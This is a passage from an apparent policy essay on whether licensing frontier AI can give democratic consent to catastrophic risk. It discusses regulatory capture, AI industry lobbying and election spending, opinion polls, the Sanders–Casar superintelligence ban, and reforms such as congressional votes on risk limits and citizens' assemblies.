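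The best reply is that foreigners have no vote now either, and a farmer in Kenya is probably safer if Congress restrains American developers than if the developers restrain themselves. A license would then improve the farmer's position, but the farmer still would not have authorized the decision. Congress could narrow this gap a little by counting foreign and American deaths equally when it sets the limit and by letting foreign regulators submit evidence against an application.

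Future people cannot vote, comment or sue, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. A legislature doesn't have to settle the question, because most living voters care whether their grandchildren have a world to live in. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. An AI law could give a similar official the right to appeal an approval, much as the Center for AI Policy's draft gave a role to a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest.

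### Cover for a race

Another worry is that developers will race to build stronger models regardless of the law, and a license will only make the race look respectable. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an AI forum post, gives the fictional example of Alice, who works on a company's safety team. She wants more time to study a model that worries her although it has passed the standard checks. Her manager reminds her that her job is to get models through the official standards, which everyone at the company knows are out of date. People in many regulated industries would find the manager's response familiar.

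A license might make the AI race safer even if it can't stop it. A family that survives because the law required a filter would not care whether the license also made the risk legitimate. That is a good argument that the law is useful, and it may be reason enough to pass it. But if officials would have approved every application whatever the evidence, the public never had a choice, and the license only approved what the developers were going to do anyway. Whether a license makes the risk democratically legitimate therefore depends largely on whether the agency could refuse one.

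### Could the agency say no?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the drug agency's refusals effective. It defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Each power strengthens the other. Because officials can keep a product off the market, companies run more tests and follow the agency's methods more closely. Companies also want to stay on good terms with the agency because they will need approval for future drugs. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar point about fines, which rich technology companies can treat as a budget item. Losing access to the market is much harder to budget for. Frontier developers release models often, so this threat ought to work on them too.

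However, drug approval depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Carpenter and Ezell's comparison comes down to roughly this:

| What officials need | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product to approve | A molecule that stays the same | A model that developers and users keep modifying |
| Tests for known dangers | Long experience with problems such as liver damage | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined |
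| A view of the testing | Outside clinics take part, and officials know about the trials | Developers do much of the testing privately |
| A way to catch violators | Doctors and insurers notice unapproved products | Huge training runs use a lot of computing, but smaller projects may go unseen |

A rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but a model denied release would still pose dangers from theft and internal use. Testers also tend to look for problems that someone has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

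Oversight also takes people. The US government agencies that supervise banks employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, while S. 5616 would have allowed its AI office at most 50 special hires. Even the FDA has trouble overseeing products once they are on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

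Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell do not call approval regulation impossible for AI. The industry is easier to monitor because it has few leading developers and training is extremely expensive. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from weaker forms of regulation and improving the tests. Guha and colleagues found that licensing and its alternatives can all fail to serve their goals. Stanford HAI's summary warns that a license could even reduce safety by hindering useful safety research. An academic who needs to modify a dangerous model to study it might not be able to afford a permit. A research exemption would help, though companies would try to use it.

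An agency with excellent tests would still have to withstand political pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Refusing either company's next flagship model could reduce the value of the stock market by hundreds of billions of dollars, and many people's pensions would lose value too. The White House might not support the refusal either. According to a Hoover Institution paper, President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. An agency head whom the President can fire would hesitate to block a model outright.

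Officials would probably find it easier to refuse a license before training, when the company has spent less and no customers are waiting, but they would also know less about the model then.

### Who gets to shape the rules

Officials may also stop wanting to refuse licenses if the industry captures the regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI closely fits all three conditions.

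For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might cause it. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information.

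The study is small and records opinions, so it cannot show how much influence companies have. Its main finding is still useful, because conflict-of-interest rules for an agency's staff would not address agenda-setting. A developer can shape a license years before the agency exists, for instance by persuading legislators to discuss how to test a model instead of whether anyone should build it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture regulations they created. The history of licensing gives him some support. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, and the largest changes to SB 1047 followed a letter from Anthropic. Some of this influence reflects expertise, and legislators would write worse laws without it, but they have few ways to tell good advice from self-interest.

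The companies are also spending much more on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These sums are small for such rich companies, but very few of the people who would bear the risk can hire a lobbyist.

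Election spending was far larger. The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter rules on political money, counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that these super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

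The money came from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The network Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In the Democratic primary for a New York House seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

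After that race, the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost, as did most Republicans whom either network supported. Stan reports that Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

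It would therefore be wrong to say that the industry bought the new Congress. Representative Thomas Massie told his followers that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it", and the election gives some reason to think he is too pessimistic. But the industry can influence Congress without defeating candidates. A member who saw millions of dollars spent on one primary may decide to leave AI alone, and lobbyists work on clauses that few voters will ever read. Even Public First's money is a problem, because if a developer helps elect the people who write a strict law, they may base it on that developer's idea of an acceptable risk.

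### Can a poll give permission?

If Congress listens too much to companies, one might ask the public directly. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In a Politico poll described in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), about two in three respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

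The Future of Life Institute polled about 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025. According to a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A random sample of that size is accurate to within about two percentage points. But the Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and as with the SB 1047 poll, the wording matters more than the sampling. "Until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with, and "guardrails" is even vaguer because it could mean a published safety policy or a total ban.

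The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* notes a January 2022 poll that came close to asking about a license. In that poll, 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs. The poll predates ChatGPT's release, and even a current majority for a licensing agency would not settle what the agency should approve.

A poll cannot authorize a catastrophic risk. Respondents choose from the pollster's options in a few seconds, without hearing the arguments or being warned that their answer might count as consent. A woman who tells a pollster that she could accept a "small" danger has not agreed to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing her children. Polls are better evidence that consent is missing. If only one person in twenty supports the way companies are developing AI, the companies can hardly claim to have the public's permission.

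The November ballot measures on data centers carried more authority. Giella reports that voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development. These votes followed public campaigns and were legally binding. Most of the voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and noise, so the results can't easily be read as a judgment on extinction risk. Still, voters in an American town can now block a data center where a company would train its models, though they have no comparable way to block the models themselves.

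### Prohibition until people agree

Some campaigners want public agreement to come before any license. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Institute complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

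The Statement addresses whether anybody should be able to apply for a license, a question that licensing bills usually skip, and it puts the burden on the people who want to build the technology. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define "strong public buy-in," so a poll could meet the condition or fail it depending on the wording. The United States has no national referendum, so the obvious test would be an act of Congress, but the Statement doesn't specify how large a majority would be enough. These gaps are forgivable in a single sentence that people of very different politics had to sign, but a law would have to fill them.

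Senator Sanders turned a similar idea into legislation. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their own safety pledges and asking them to pause. In September he and Representative Casar announced legislation for a ban and pause. The statement from his Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that the American people "and people throughout the world must determine that future". In the Senate on December 1, he called AI a national emergency. He allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

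Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Congress itself would ban superintelligence. That is more democratic than leaving the decision to an agency, as long as people can tell what the ban covers. The summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models on sale in 2026 arguably qualify. Since individuals could face 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", Congress would need to define the term much more carefully.

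For advanced systems below the line, the bill is less democratic than Sanders's language suggests. Congress would not vote again before the pause ended, and the summary includes no limit on risk, so the new department would choose one. Sanders's earlier bill on data centers, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), was much blunter, but it would have stopped construction until Congress voted to enact safeguards against AI's dangers.

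According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the pause would be for and argued that it could itself make an AI takeover more likely. That could happen if careful companies stopped while careless ones caught up. People who would have benefited from faster medical research did not agree to a pause either, so a pause needs democratic approval as much as a license does. The main difference is that Congress can end a mistaken pause, although it might not regain a lost lead.

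### Giving the public more of the decision

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups asked the Senate to ensure that the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. An agency acting alone could satisfy that request. Several reforms would go further by bringing the decision about what risk to accept closer to voters.

The most direct way to authorize the risk democratically is to make Congress vote on the risk limit. A licensing law could require a joint resolution to change the limit, as S. 2938 does for changes to its definition of an advanced system. The agency would propose a new limit, estimate the expected deaths and explain how uncertain that estimate was. Congress would then have to vote yes or no within, say, 60 days and without a filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements. If it rejected the proposal or failed to vote,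 the stricter existing limit would stay in force. Voting on individual models would be a bad idea, because members know little about virology tests and every company would lobby for its own product.

Members could use help in choosing. Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, discusses decisions in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". The framework she uses would let people other than the usual experts help judge the evidence. A citizens' assembly is one way to do that. In Ireland in 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a judge, heard evidence on abortion over several weekends. They recommended changing the law, a parliamentary committee considered their recommendation, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

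An assembly on AI could discuss which dangers would be worth accepting for which benefits. Its members would not need campaign money, and companies could not court them years in advance. But nobody elects an assembly or can remove it, and whoever picks the expert witnesses has a lot of influence. Ireland dealt with this by letting voters make the final decision. In the United States, Congress would make that decision, and it could ignore the assembly, though it would have to do so in public.

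Expiry dates would force Congress to reconsider the question, but they can also remove protections. When a disclosure or testing program like the one in S. 2938 ends, developers have fewer duties. If a whole licensing statute expired, its prohibition would end too, and companies could immediately release models without a license. It would be safer to make the prohibition permanent and let the agency's authority to issue new licenses lapse unless Congress renewed it. Developers would object, correctly, that Congress could then block new models by doing nothing. Letting already licensed models stay on the market would reduce the disruption.

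Senator Elissa Slotkin has suggested a permanent House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek. Such a committee could build up expertise that most members of Congress lack and review secret test results. But the atomic energy committee, which Congress abolished in 1977, became one of nuclear power's main champions and helped produce the Price–Anderson cap on liability, so a new committee would need members who doubt the technology as well as members who want to promote it.

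Only an international agreement would give people outside the United States any real part in the decision. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek one. Several executives say they would cooperate. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also stopped, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Newsweek reports that Amodei is open to a verifiable pause that includes China but considers one unlikely. Treaties with inspections are meant for situations like this, where each party would stop if the others did.

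Under a treaty, consent would still come from governments, some of which do not answer to their own people. If China signed, that would not show that ordinary Chinese citizens had accepted the risk, but the treaty would give their government a way to object before an American agency approved a model that could kill them.
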